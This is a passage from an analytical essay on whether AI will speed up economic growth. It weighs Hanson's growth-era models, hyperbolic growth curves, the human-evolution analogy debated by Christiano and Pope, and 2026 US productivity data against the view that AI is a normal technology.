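Narayanan and Kapoor have partly protected their argument from testing. They admit that many readers find the thesis "almost tautological", and say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. This is consistent with their main claim, which is about adoption, but it means that no achievement in AI research counts against their thesis until the economy changes.

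They have also made riskier predictions. In 2025, they said the world in 2027 would be much like it was then. With a few weeks to go, this looks right for most hospitals and offices but wrong for mathematics departments. They also wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That looks much less certain now that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, although people still direct the work.

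### Hanson's growth eras

If nothing in history had ever dramatically changed the pace of growth, we should be more suspicious of anyone who says AI will. The economist Robin Hanson looked for such changes in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He modeled estimates of world product (the value of everything people produce) over the past two million years as a series of eras, each with its own constant growth rate.

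Hanson tried two models. One adds four eras together, and the other uses three eras with transitions that can be sudden or gradual.

| Era | Doubling time with three eras | Doubling time with four eras |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Early industry | | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next era, if the pattern continues | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 18 days to 4 years |

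To get the last row, Hanson assumes that the next era will speed up growth by the same factor as one of the earlier changes. In the three-era model, growth became about 246 times as fast with farming and about 144 times as fast again with industry. He gets a third ratio by treating the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier era. He puts the next change within about a century.

The table offers little support for a doubling time as short as two weeks. The two models fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 percent. Yet the forecast for the next doubling time can rise from two weeks to four years, about a hundredfold, if we count industrialisation as two changes instead of one. The forecast is this sensitive because it relies on only two or three past transitions.

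Hanson tested the method by fitting both models to data up to 1900. The four-era model predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-era model predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the arrival of the industrial era about forty years too late. Industrial growth was already well under way in 1900, so the test shows that the four-era model can extend an era that has begun, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

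A harder test is to imagine someone using the method in 1700. They would have known of one transition, from hunting to farming, which made growth 246 times as fast. Applying the same ratio to farming's doubling time of 909 years gives a next doubling time of 3.7 years. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of the world economy has taken since the year 0, and the shortest took 15 years, ending in 1975. The forecaster would have correctly predicted that growth was about to become far faster, when nearly everyone else would have dismissed the idea, but would have overestimated its speed by a factor of four.

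Hanson's preferred three-era model has also predicted growth poorly since he published it. It implies that the world economy should be moving toward a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12 percent a year. Christiano's list shows the opposite, with doublings of 20 years and then more than 20 after 1975. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth in the last half-century fell far behind the long-run trend.

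Perhaps there were no separate eras at all, and growth simply sped up as the economy got bigger. A contributor to the discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* models this by making the growth rate proportional to

*y*^*B*,

where *y* is world product. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and output reaches infinity on a definite date. The contributor estimates *B* at about 0.55 for the last 12,000 years, which makes each doubling take 68 percent as long as the previous one. This is the same kind of acceleration as in the model of AI research when better software outpaces the growing difficulty of ideas. But the smooth model is also surprised by how large the economy was in 1820, which suggests that growth did come partly in bursts.

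Curves of this kind have produced wrong predictions before. In 1960 three researchers fitted one to world population and predicted that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has now passed. Population growth had begun to slow within a decade of their paper, because people chose to have fewer children as they grew richer. No one could have predicted this change from the curve alone.

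Hanson wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" a faster era. His most useful observation may be that the spread of science could have driven the industrial era. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. If science did drive that era, a technology that does science could plausibly cause another one. This argument depends on whether AI can do the science and doesn't require counting eras.

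### From apes to humans

Human evolution is the other popular precedent for a change in kind. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor roughly six or seven million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains but have similar parts. Yet the two species differ greatly in what they can do with technology: chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts, while humans have traveled to the Moon. Some forecasters conclude that a modest change in a mind's design can produce an enormous gain in ability, and that one generation of AI might surpass the previous one by a similar margin.

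Paul Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for this ability until very recently. Evolution selects for having surviving offspring, and strength or good eyesight helped most animals do that more than the ability to plan a bridge. Once general intelligence began to help our ancestors have surviving offspring, it improved steadily. Humans are also better than chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for, but by a much smaller margin. AI developers have been trying to make their systems more intelligent all along, so Christiano sees no reason to expect the same sudden change of direction.

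This answers the general argument well but is weaker for particular abilities. For example, models' judgment might improve suddenly if someone found an easy way to score research plans, because developers would start selecting for something they had neglected.

Quintin Pope (2023) gives a different explanation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, whose title refers to a predicted moment when AI suddenly becomes much more capable. He argues that the human leap came from culture. A chimpanzee learns a great deal in its lifetime, but most of that knowledge is lost when it dies. Humans found a way to pass knowledge on, so each generation could start from what the last had learned.

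He supports this with a rough calculation. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments, while evolution makes one. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does. Equating one brain adjustment with one step of evolution is little more than a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if that guess were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

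Developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of the computing power for a new model into one large training run and keep the result, so a better model has no comparable loss to prevent. If Pope is right about what caused the leap, human evolution fails Hesse's condition for a good analogy, because AI training lacks the feature that made the leap possible.

There may be a smaller version of it, though. Language models lose what they learn in a conversation when it ends, like animals whose knowledge dies with them. If developers found a way to combine what millions of copies learned, AI could improve faster than its training alone would suggest. How much faster is unclear, since many of the copies are learning the same things.

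Pope still thinks AI might improve very quickly, either by doing AI research or by gathering its own training data, for instance by running biology experiments. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human leap, and recommends studying both in current systems instead of estimating their speed from what happened to our ancestors.

### What the productivity figures show

AI capability gains have accelerated, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. American productivity growth has not sped up. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to the average since the 1940s.

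Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably say that they predicted this, and some people who reject the rest of their argument agree with them here. One is the journalist Derek Thompson, who asks whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan summarise his view in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. In their summary, the economy looked as it would with any other general-purpose technology. Growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. But Thompson thinks AI's dangers are abnormal, because new abilities can surprise even its developers.

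The other side can point out that 2.1 percent is nearly twice the average of the 2010s. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* describes a disagreement between two economists about productivity growth. Robert Gordon noted that it averaged only 1.1 percent in that decade. Erik Brynjolfsson forecast a rise of more than 60 percent in the 2020s, to about 1.8 percent a year, possibly after a dip while companies reorganised. A year at 2.1 percent fits his forecast. However, he bases it on AI being a general-purpose technology like earlier ones, so even if he is right, it won't show that AI is unlike them.

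People who think AI is different also have a good explanation for the ordinary figure, which is that AI still does only a small part of the economy's work. *Lab vs. Life* cites a study from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study estimated the productivity gain at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That implies a 25 percent improvement during those hours, which is large for the people involved but easy to miss in national statistics. Some of AI's greatest achievements would hardly appear in those statistics, since something like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't sold and would add almost nothing to measured output.

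Even explosive growth looks unremarkable while it is small. In one scenario, a fully automated part of the economy makes up 0.1 percent of output and doubles every year. In another, AI spreads in the ordinary way and adds a further 0.1 percentage points to growth each year.

| Year | Extra growth with ordinary spread | Extra growth with yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
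| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

Nobody could tell these scenarios apart in the first three years, because productivity growth often changes by a percentage point from one year to the next for other reasons. The difference would be obvious by the sixth year. We don't know whether 2026 is an early year in the second column or the third, or whether AI has started on either path.

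A single year's productivity figure or a modest improvement would therefore be weak evidence on whether AI differs from earlier technologies. The 1920s, when electrification raised productivity most, are a useful benchmark. In that decade, output per unit of labour and capital combined grew by about 2 percent a year across the private American economy, and output per hour in manufacturing grew by about 5 percent. If output per hour across the whole economy grew by more than 5 percent a year for several years, and kept rising, AI would be having a larger effect than electricity ever did. Growth of 3 percent would be excellent news for most people but would fit either argument.

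Productivity also has to be read alongside the speed of AI research, because the two arguments are mainly about different things.

| | Output per hour keeps growing at 2 to 3 percent | Growth passes 5 percent and keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress stops accelerating | AI is a normal technology | AI spreads unusually fast, but people still limit invention |
| AI progress keeps accelerating | AI can invent, but the outside world limits its effects | AI is unlike earlier technologies in both respects |

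The figures for late 2026 best fit the lower left cell, although one year of faster research is a short record. In that cell, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy for a while, and their opponents about research. If AI research is still accelerating in 2035 and output per hour is still growing at 2 percent, the outside obstacles will have been much stronger than most people at AI companies expect. If growth passes 5 percent by 2030 and keeps climbing, companies will have reorganised around AI in less than a quarter of the time they took with the dynamo.
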